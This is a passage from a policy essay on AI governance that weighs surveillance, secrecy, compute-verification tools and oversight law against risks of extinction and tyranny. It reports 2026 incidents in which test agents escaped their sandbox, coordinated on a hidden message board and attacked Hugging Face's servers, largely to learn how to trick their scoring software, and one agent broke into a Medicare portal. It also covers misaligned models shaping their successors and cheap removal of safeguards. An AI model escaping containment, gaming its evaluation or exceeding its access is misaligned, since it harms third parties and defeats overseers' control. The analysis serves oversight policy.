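They assume an institution that already has overwhelming military and economic power and can build AI that does what it wants. The founders first record their aims in detail. The record could consist of written instructions, AI systems that understand those instructions or, if the technology ever existed, software copies of the founders' minds. AI systems then govern, police and defend the territory according to the record. Human officials grow old and may come to doubt the ideology, but the institution can keep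 an exact copy of an AI from its first day and consult it centuries later.

Digital information lasts because computers can compare copies and repair the damaged ones. Suppose a regime keeps 11 copies of its founding aims, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted every year. Once a year, computers compare the copies and restore any that differ from the majority. The record is lost only if at least six are corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that is about one in two billion. Over a million years, the total risk would be about 0.04%.

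The regime could protect its decisions in a similar way. Several AI systems could review each important order, and the regime could replace any system whose judgement had drifted from the original. It could also spread its computers over a large area so that no single earthquake or rebellion could destroy them all.

But these calculations assume that the copies fail independently. If all 11 share a design fault, they can all make the same mistake, and comparing them would not reveal it. The founders might also have left their aims unclear. An instruction to protect the nation could survive unchanged for a thousand years without settling whether people who had moved to another planet still belonged to it. Original AI systems or copied minds might resolve such questions, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, but they would be applying old ideas to situations the founders never imagined.

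The argument is about what would be possible, and the hardest part would be meeting its starting conditions. Researchers don't yet know how to make AI reliably pursue its builders' aims. A regime that couldn't do this would risk losing power to its own machines, which would be a different catastrophe. The founders would also have to agree for long enough to build the system, and each might fear that another founder would write its final instructions.

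### Whether rulers could stop rivals

Leicht argues that a state's lockdown of AI could be stable, even though a regime with perfectly loyal AI could still fall if somebody outside it built a stronger system. While rulers in earlier centuries couldn't use a printing press to stop other people from printing, a government with the most advanced AI could use it to watch for rival developers, monitor chips, and improve its own models too fast for anyone else to catch up.

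Leicht thinks AI is easier to control than some earlier technologies because it depends on large data centres, expensive chips and heavy investment. Governments failed to control encryption because anyone could copy the software. This difference may shrink as better methods let smaller clusters do the same work. Rulers would be using better AI to search for these clusters, but that wouldn't necessarily make a few chips in a basement easy to find.

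The larger difficulty is that American officials can restrict American companies but not Chinese developers, who are only months behind. In a footnote to his chapter, Caplan considered Bostrom's suggestion that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI might use it to subdue the rest of the world. He thought modern communications made it highly implausible that any country could keep a monopoly on the breakthrough long enough to do so. He wrote this in 2008, before there was much reason to think that AI might soon speed up its own development, but the short leads of recent years support his view.

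A lockdown in one country could therefore last a long time, and be terrible for the people living there, without becoming an existential catastrophe. To threaten humanity's whole future, the rulers would need to conquer, outpace or cooperate with other powers. Critics of an AI treaty worry about cooperation, because a treaty that kept everyone else from building advanced AI would also protect two authoritarian governments from new rivals. But under such a treaty, the citizens and officials of one signatory could still compare their lives with life in other countries. Caplan thought this comparison was one of the forces that ended Soviet and Maoist totalitarianism.

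No regime has had the tools these arguments describe, so any claim of permanence is conjecture. Past dictatorships can't settle the question, partly because they provide so few independent cases. Caplan counted the collapse of the Soviet bloc as roughly one data point, since each country's fall helped cause the next. He also noted that ordinary authoritarian governments have been much more durable than totalitarian ones, because they can provide reasonable prosperity and let people travel without losing their loyalty. A future regime might need only enough control to keep its leaders in office. This would be easier than remaking human nature, and even imperfect AI could help.

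### The danger of leaving AI unmonitored

Rejecting surveillance wouldn't remove the risk of tyranny. A company or government that won an unmonitored race could keep its best model for itself, which is the exclusive-access route to a coup. If only the winner's staff knew what the model could do, no one else would know to respond. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of authoritarian lock-in high for a national project that raced ahead, and lower for an internationally enforced halt.

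Some kinds of monitoring could therefore make a coup harder. Inspectors could test military AI for secret loyalties before the army adopted it. A developer could log what its most senior employees asked its models to do, so that a chief executive couldn't secretly use a thousand copies to plot a coup. A register of chips could help reveal a hidden project.

These protections work only if the inspectors can act against the person who is plotting. Officials who report to the president may catch a company's chief executive, but they are unlikely to stop the president. A ruler could also use the logs meant to expose a plot to find out which engineers had refused to help him. Leicht accepts that national-security controls are coming and wants to spread them among intelligence and civilian agencies, Congress, and outside evaluators. He admits that none of his proposals would withstand a government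 that was fully determined to take control.

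## The case that secrecy makes AI development less safe

Secrecy could cause a catastrophe even if nobody running an AI project wanted to abuse it. Developers make mistakes, and the more closely they guard a project, the fewer people can catch those mistakes. People who make this argument usually agree with Aschenbrenner and MIRI that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They conclude that outsiders must be able to see what the most capable models do and why their developers consider them safe.

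### Too few people checking

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, makes this argument at length in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, that he left OpenAI because he had gradually lost hope that it would handle AGI responsibly.

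Kokotajlo guesses that companies typically have a new capability three to nine months before they announce it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep their system secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition or a shutdown. Meanwhile they would use it to build better systems. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a smaller group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

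Some faults in an AI system would lead it to stop people from noticing or fixing them. Kokotajlo thinks a single fault of this kind could be catastrophic in a system with wide access and responsibilities. He also expects the people in charge to have a strong motive to believe they haven't taken a huge risk. He thinks a secret project would most likely produce a misaligned AI that its makers believe is safe.

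Suppose a model has a subtle fault, and each person who studies it has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If 30 people study the model, there is about a 3% chance that somebody finds the fault. If 10,000 people study it, the chance is over 99.99%. Widely shared secrets leak for the same reason, because each person who knows a secret has a small chance of revealing it.

But this calculation assumes that people notice faults independently. Colleagues who rely on the same tests and believe the same theories may all overlook the same fault, so adding a few outsiders could help more than adding many employees. Outsiders also raise false alarms. If 1% of 10,000 researchers wrongly reported a danger, the developer would have 100 mistaken reports to sort through and might miss a correct one.

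Telling the government about a secret project wouldn't necessarily make it safer. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to tell the president about the project early, because a president who first heard of it from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew might consider the whistleblower a traitor. The White House would also hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them could leak.

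Kokotajlo used to think that openness was bad for humanity because it would start a race that someone reckless might win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will probably find out about an American AGI project even if the American public doesn't. He points out that the Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union.

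He proposes a compromise in which companies publish their findings but keep their weights closed. They would post the test scores of their best internal models and let at least 10,000 outside researchers test, under heavy monitoring, every model still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe, and let employees criticise it in public without asking permission.

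Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner with less secrecy. He replies that foreign spies will know anyway, but that reply is weaker for terrorist groups, which have no large intelligence service. Giving thousands of outside testers access would also give rivals more chances to train their own models on the models' answers, as OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of doing. The same few people would still make the decisions, though many more could argue with them. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in the argument, and is even less confident in any particular policy.

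### Models that only insiders use

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing AI just before its public release isn't enough. Most product testing protects the customer, as in METR's examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. But unlike a toy in a warehouse, a model can do damage while only its developer has it, because employees may misuse it, thieves may copy it, or it may misuse its access to the company's computers.

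Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined internal deployment in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, and Apollo found almost no rules governing it.

Apollo was most worried about two outcomes. In the first, a company uses a misaligned model for AI research. The model helps build its successors and could pass its aims on to them, while the work speeds up and staff check less of it. In the second, a company uses its private models to gain power that no outside institution can restrain, which resembles the exclusive-access route to a coup.

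Apollo recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, decide who may use each model and for what, and give selected information to governments. Apollo's plan is less open than Kokotajlo's and would reveal less to rivals, but it would leave most independent researchers unable to check the developer's reasoning.

### Chernobyl and Oak Ridge

Nuclear history has older examples of secrecy that hid a danger from the people who had to avoid it.

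The reactors at Chernobyl had a fault in their emergency shutdown system. Control rods slow a reactor by absorbing neutrons, but these rods had graphite sections, which absorb far fewer neutrons than water does. If operators pulled nearly all the rods out, pushing them back in first replaced water with graphite at the bottom of the core and briefly raised the power there. Engineers observed the effect at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983.

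In April 1986, during a test that had left a reactor at Chernobyl unstable, the operators pressed the shutdown button with most of the control rods withdrawn. The power surged and the reactor exploded. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency found in 1992 that the designers had already recommended changes to the equipment and the operating instructions, but nobody had made them at Chernobyl. According to Adam Higginbotham's history *Midnight in Chernobyl* (2019), officials had also kept the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor near Leningrad from staff at other plants.

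Secrecy was only one cause. The operators broke rules during the test, and the specialists who knew about the fault seem to have thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. But the operators had no reason to expect that a shutdown button could increase the power. Secrecy also misled foreign experts. The same advisory group had mostly blamed the operators in 1986, when it depended on what Soviet officials told it.

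At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, thousands of people enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project without knowing what it was for. Enough enriched uranium stored close together can start a chain reaction. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, though there wouldn't be a bomb-sized explosion. Water slows the neutrons and makes a reaction easier to start, so uranium stored in wet conditions becomes dangerous in much smaller amounts than a bomb needs.

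Richard Feynman's 1975 lecture "Los Alamos from Below" describes a visit by his fellow physicist Emilio Segrè to the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Segrè saw workers moving containers of uranium solution, which they planned to handle the same way once the uranium was enriched. The army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required, but didn't know about the effect of water. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. On instructions from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, he said the laboratory couldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the danger arose. The officers agreed to tell them, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant.

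Feynman was an entertaining storyteller looking back 30 years, so some details may be too neat. But the solution he describes required only a modest disclosure, because the engineers could learn about the one hazard they needed to understand without receiving the design of the bomb.

At Chernobyl and Oak Ridge, somebody already understood the danger and only had to tell others. With AI, there may be nobody inside the company who understands it. The two cases are therefore better evidence for telling staff what they need to know than for Kokotajlo's claim that thousands of outsiders would discover faults the staff had missed.

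### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI used only for internal research caused a serious accident. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products. Hundreds of agents, copies of a model that can act on a computer, escaped the isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers, mostly between 11 and 13 July.

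Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to make the attack public. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI didn't yet know either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI realised it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

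OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An internal team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission and that one was using an improvised message board, as OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Security staff repaired the affected system in early July and testing resumed. The leaders of that response didn't realise that agents had been communicating with each other.

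OpenAI attributes the failure to weak procedures for passing on warnings, and ordinary disorganisation would explain it just as well as the company's rules against sharing information between teams.

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR published a separate one with Redwood Research, which studies ways to control untrustworthy AI. The reports found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that most of the agents wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could trick it. Many people had thought the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test, but the agents could already produce those. A developer that believed they were after the answers might try to prevent another attack simply by hiding the answers better.

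The outside investigators had limited access. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment from OpenAI but agreed with the company to study only the agents' behaviour, not its safeguards, the full extent of the breach or the quality of its own investigation. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had chosen, so they couldn't investigate the warnings in May and June.

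METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Developers could allow all this on their own premises without publishing weights.

OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened, so announcing it sooner couldn't have prevented it. Telling outside experts about the warning signs in May might have helped, if one of them had seen the danger and OpenAI had listened. But the general problem was already public. In May, a METR report described 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from test environments. OpenAI contributed to that report and still missed what was happening on its own computers.

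Better monitoring would probably have done more. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI designed that system knowing about the break-in, but it already had similar monitoring elsewhere and hadn't applied it to these tests.

Disclosure was more useful afterwards. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta also said their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. OpenAI searched its records for similar cases and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

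### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. The portal held national statistics and no patients' medical histories, Jose and Thomas reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (2026).

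Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released to parliament. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, so it stayed out of public view for 97 days:

| Period | Length | Who is known to have been aware |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
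| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and a growing number of officials |

OpenAI may have found out slightly earlier, because 12 August is only the date by which its security team had recorded the incident.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said OpenAI had since learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

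An email in August would have let the government start repairing the portal four weeks sooner, before criminals could find the same weakness, though it couldn't have undone the June break-in. Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Hugging Face had detected its intruder, but the Australian government depended entirely on the developer to admit the breach.

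Some of the delay was the government's fault. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody dealt with it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. OpenAI has since become faster, and told the New South Wales state government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

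The government then withheld information too. Albanese had said that investigators would look into why official systems missed the break-in. In November he published 18 recommendations but not the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider making companies report AI safety incidents. The findings may describe weaknesses that other attackers could use, which would be a good reason to remove those passages but not obviously a reason to withhold the rest.

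### Whether the models themselves should be open

Some people want developers to publish the weights as well. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, defended this view in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He was responding to proposals for governments to license frontier AI development.

Howard compared general-purpose models to computers and pens, whose makers can't guarantee that nobody will use them to cause harm. He argued that if the law required such a guarantee, developers could never release a full model. A few companies and governments would keep full models for themselves, everyone else would get restricted products, and people who wanted power would compete to join those with full access. He preferred to regulate harmful uses and let the public study the models and defend itself with them.

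Hugging Face's experience supports part of this argument. When its staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on their own computers, which also kept sensitive data inside the company. Hugging Face added that it wasn't arguing against safeguards on commercial models. Giving security teams approved access to those models might have solved the same problem.

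The main objection to publishing weights is that nobody can take them back. If a company discovered that a published model helped people make biological weapons, it could only ask everyone who had downloaded the model to delete their copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 retraining a version of Meta's Llama 2 so that it almost never refused harmful requests.

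Howard's confidence that most people would use AI well is reasonable if good uses can outweigh or repair the harm from bad ones. It is much less reassuring if a single person could use a model to start a pandemic. His case was stronger for the models of 2023 than for models that can break into well-defended companies. OpenAI expects that open models will soon be able to do what its agents did.

Keeping some weights secret is justified because copying them can't be undone, but keeping incidents secret needs a separate justification. One is that a victim needs time to fix a weakness before criminals hear about it. That usually supports a short delay before telling the public and no delay before telling the victim. OpenAI could have warned Australia in August without revealing any of its weights or training methods.

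## The case for limited oversight with built-in safeguards

Someone who fears both superintelligence and a police state might prefer narrower oversight. Outsiders would watch the few companies and data centres capable of building dangerous AI, the rules would be public, and no official or company could run the system alone. This depends on technology that is mostly unfinished and laws that are mostly still bills.

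### Answering one question and no others

A bar that checks a customer's driving licence needs to know only whether she is old enough to drink, but it also learns her name and address. Structured transparency is meant to prevent such unnecessary disclosure. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), which credits the researcher Eric Drexler with the term, describes technical tools that let people share information much more selectively than they do now. The tools should keep the inputs private, prevent the output from revealing them, and prove that both are genuine. The parties also need a way to control who may change the rules for sharing information.

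Suppose that a law bans training runs above 10^25 operations. An inspector has to find out whether a company obeyed it, but doesn't need to see the company's code, training data or users. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed a method, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises. A simplified version would go like this:

1. Before training starts, the company declares which chips it will use, and the inspector confirms that they are there.
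2. During the run, the chips regularly save a copy of the model's weights and compute a hash of each copy. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. Only the hashes go to the inspector.
3. Afterwards, the inspector picks some stretches of the run at random. The company loads the saved weights and data for those stretches onto a computer that both sides trust.
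4. That computer checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training and confirms that it produces the next saved copy.
5. The computer works out the total number of operations and gives the inspector a single answer: above the limit or below it.

The company can't substitute other files later, because their hashes wouldn't match. The inspector can check random stretches of the run instead of repeating all of it. If the company had falsified 1% of a very large number of stretches, checking 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch.

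The two sides may struggle to agree on a computer they both trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead describes running the check inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The check covers a few layers of the model at a time, so the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

The method fails if the company trains a second model on chips it never declared. No hash would reveal that, so inspectors would still need satellite images, purchase records or informants to find hidden data centres.

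### How ready the tools are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 such methods in April 2026, on a scale from deployable to speculative. These six matter most here:

| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites in person | Deployable now | Takes many inspectors and can't be continuous |
| Metering a site's electricity | Deployable now for rough estimates | Can't tell AI training from, say, a climate simulation |
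| Checking a chip's location with software | Near-term | Cheats might build equipment to fake the signals |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype that resists tampering |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | Nobody has a method that is both efficient and provably secure |
| Several parties' consent to each large run | Speculative | No prototype |

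A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal could travel further and back in that time. A slow reply proves little, since the network may just be busy. By one estimate, a worldwide system would cost under $1 million over several years. It would help catch smugglers, but it wouldn't show what anyone was using the chips for.

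Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers built the counters for debugging, and an owner might be able to falsify the counts. A more secure design would spread 10,000 tiny circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. The chip would stop working once it had used up its authorised allowance.

Electricity meters leave a lot of room for cheating, though they sound like a simpler solution. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much computation an operator could hide from a meter. In the worst case, the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. An operator who matched the energy use of honest work could hide at least 41%.

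Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%. That could still be too much. A data centre that can perform 10^25 operations a month could use 5.9% of its capacity to exceed the limit of 10^24 in MIRI's draft treaty in less than two months.

Inspectors could also record everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. This would provide raw evidence of what the chips had done without requiring a processor that both sides trust. It wouldn't reveal undeclared chips either.

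Requiring several parties' consent is the least developed method, although some of the mathematics dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to split a secret key among several people. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives one point on the line. Any two people can draw the line and find the key. One person alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any height. A company, a regulator and a court could each hold a share of the key that starts a large training run. They would still have to agree on who chooses the key-holders and what happens if one doesn't respond.

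A 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, called AI verification "still in its infancy" and said that barely 50 people work on it worldwide, even by some optimistic measures. The report proposes a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how they will use real chips, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would test verification systems better than a demonstration by their inventors, who have no reason to break them.

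### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The state's attorney general can ask a court for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

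New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and leaves whistleblowers to rely on the state's general employment law.

According to the Institute for Progress, neither law would have made OpenAI disclose the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and the attack hurt nobody. This gap is serious because regulators can learn from a near miss what to fix before anyone dies.

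Federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. It would also place outside evaluators inside the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A 2025 bill would strengthen whistleblower protection.

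None of these bills had become law by late November. Democrats won large majorities in that month's elections, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting might get that many votes.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants the government to make embedded reviewers compulsory. A good reason to do so is that companies can drop voluntary commitments. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped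 a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and that its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Evaluators also need time, access and a way to make companies act. Testing periods at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argues that outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools to back them up. A paper she co-wrote also warns of capture, where evaluators come to serve the companies they should be checking. This is more likely if the company chooses and pays the evaluators.

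Court review and expiry dates would limit the government's power. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues that officials should have to persuade a judge before shutting down a model, and that the law should set a clear threshold for acting. It cites a draft bill from Anthropic that defined catastrophic risk as contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage.

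Officials could easily apply a threshold like 50 deaths after a disaster, but beforehand they would have to predict whether a model might cause that many. This would give them back much of the discretion that Cato wants to remove, though a judge could at least make them show their evidence.

If a power has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to renew it, rather than its opponents needing one to repeal it. But if chips needed an official's signature to keep running, the law would also have to specify whether the chips would stop or run freely when the official's authority expired.

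### Ways to divide control

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes safeguards for the most centralised case, a single US government project to build AGI, without saying whether one would be a good idea. Any technician could halt a training run, but pausing it for more than about an hour would require approval from more senior staff. To start the next stage of development, the team would have to present a safety case to a board of technical experts and win more than a simple majority of its votes.

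Staff who disagreed with a decision could send a representative to argue their case before a panel without their managers learning their names. This arrangement is modeled on a procedure at the US nuclear regulator, where a three-person panel reviews technical objections.

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone might use the power to halt a run as a means of sabotage. A harder problem is the president, who could order a halt but might also want to overrule one. She wants Congress to give the board its own legal authority over the main decisions. Without that authority, the board could do little to stop a president who was determined to go ahead.

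The Institute for Progress sets a more general condition for AI policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the institute's report, that governments should avoid "establishing a new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused", for example to concentrate power in a small set of companies.

This condition is useful but hard to apply. The same report recommends that US intelligence agencies help AI companies with "information siloing" and "physical surveillance" to stop espionage, under a classified presidential memorandum. An administration could plausibly misuse that arrangement against a company's staff.

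Just Security's article proposes oversight by bodies independent of both governments and companies. Its author helped found Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. The Board now chooses its own members, but Meta still pays for it and can ignore its general recommendations. For AI, the author wants binding decisions, a wider range of funders and published records of whether companies comply.

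The comparison has limits because Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but nobody can recall leaked model weights. The author does say that a body that acts only after harm would be too slow for AI.

Another way to avoid a single powerful regulator is to have several. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with the models. This system would make it harder for an official with a grudge to punish a company. But a reckless company could stay out. Developers that joined might look for the most lenient certifier, so Ball adds safeguards to keep certifiers from competing by lowering their standards.

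Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would rather protect people with defensive technology than put anyone in charge of them. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued for developing such technology faster, including cleaner indoor air to stop pandemics and more secure software to stop hackers. Unlike a monitoring system, an air filter gives nobody power over its users, and it also helps against dangers that have nothing to do with AI.

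Better air filters wouldn't stop a superintelligence that could invent new ways to attack. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin proposed making people legally liable for harm from AI and, if that wasn't enough, building a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need signatures from three international bodies every week to keep running. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories couldn't single out one country or company.

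That rule removes much of the temptation to abuse the system, but to stop one reckless developer, the signatories would also have to stop hospitals and banks that used the same kind of chip. They might therefore wait too long to act.

### Objections from both sides

People who expect superintelligence soon think these measures would come too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that secure counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A programme that began in 2026 would finish between about 2031 and 2034. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their research by 2028. Governments could start site inspections much sooner, but an inspector who found a dangerous project would still need the power to stop it.

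Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that the United States lacks that power. It describes voluntary commitments, such as one that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, as no regulation at all. It calls for governments to license frontier AI and have legal authority to halt it.

War on the Rocks (2025) objects that disclosure rules do nothing to stop Chinese spies, and compares AI laboratories to private nuclear facilities. This objection is a reason to require strong security as well as disclosure.

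People who distrust the state worry about function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one that justified it. One example is the US government's temporary ban on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which it imposed through export controls, which are meant to govern what leaves the country. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this kind of presidential action less transparent and accountable than ordinary regulation. But Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency with clear legal powers rather than less regulation. If officials have no suitable new laws, they will probably use old ones for purposes those laws weren't meant to serve.

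Controls on chips could also expand beyond their original purpose. If a government could disable any chip whose location it couldn't verify, it might start by targeting smugglers and later threaten a country that defied it over trade.

Collecting less information reduces the danger. A meter that can reveal only one number can't be used to read anyone's messages. But training methods change, so engineers would want to update what the meter measures, and whoever controlled the updates could repurpose it. Making the design permanent would prevent that, but engineers then couldn't repair the meter when someone broke its encryption. Requiring several parties to approve each update would help, as long as they didn't all answer to the same government.

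Inspectors can be a security risk. An evaluator who works inside an AI company may see unreleased models and weaknesses in the company's security, which gives spies another person to recruit. Evaluators also make mistakes. In TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, a technology executive points out that three of the four escapes disclosed in the summer of 2026 involved errors that the same outside firm, Irregular, made in test environments.

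Inspectors may miss what matters if companies respond by showing them very little. The New Indian Express reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI without access to the model.

The Institute for Progress suggests that a trusted AI system could do some of the inspecting. It would read the company's secret records, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then wipe its memory. Both sides would have to trust whoever trained the system, since a model can be trained to secretly serve someone's interests.

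Some designers of monitoring hardware recommend open-source components, so that anyone can look for hidden functions. People would still need proof that a chip was running the published code. Secure enclaves could provide that proof, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into Intel's.

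## How to weigh a risk of extinction against a risk of permanent tyranny

People who support drastic measures against AI often begin by pointing out that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. Almost any measure that makes extinction less likely can then look justified. Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance that 10^54 people could live in the future, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth far more than saving a billion lives. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, quote this calculation as an example of how numbers can make a speculative argument look rigorous.

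Some people skip the calculation and hold that once a possible disaster is bad enough, governments must prevent it whatever the cost. Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity*, a 2014 article about climate policy, criticises this view.

Both arguments fail if the measure could itself cause an existential catastrophe. Permanent tyranny would also ruin the future for those 10^54 people, so the number cancels out of the comparison. The answer then depends on how much the measure lowers the risk of extinction, how much it raises the risk of tyranny, and how life under tyranny compares with no life at all.

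### A small model

Let e be the chance of extinction and t the chance of permanent tyranny. If the only other possible future is a free one, its chance is 1 − e − t. Suppose a free future has a value of 1, extinction has a value of 0, and a future under tyranny has a value of v. The expected value is then (1 − e − t) + tv, which simplifies to 1 − e − t(1 − v).

A measure is worth adopting, on this reckoning, if the fall in e is larger than the rise in t multiplied by (1 − v). Suppose that a surveillance programme would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 7% but raise the chance of permanent tyranny from 2% to 6%. These numbers are invented. The programme gains 3 percentage points and costs 4 × (1 − v):

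| Value of a future under tyranny (v) | Expected value without the programme | Expected value with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
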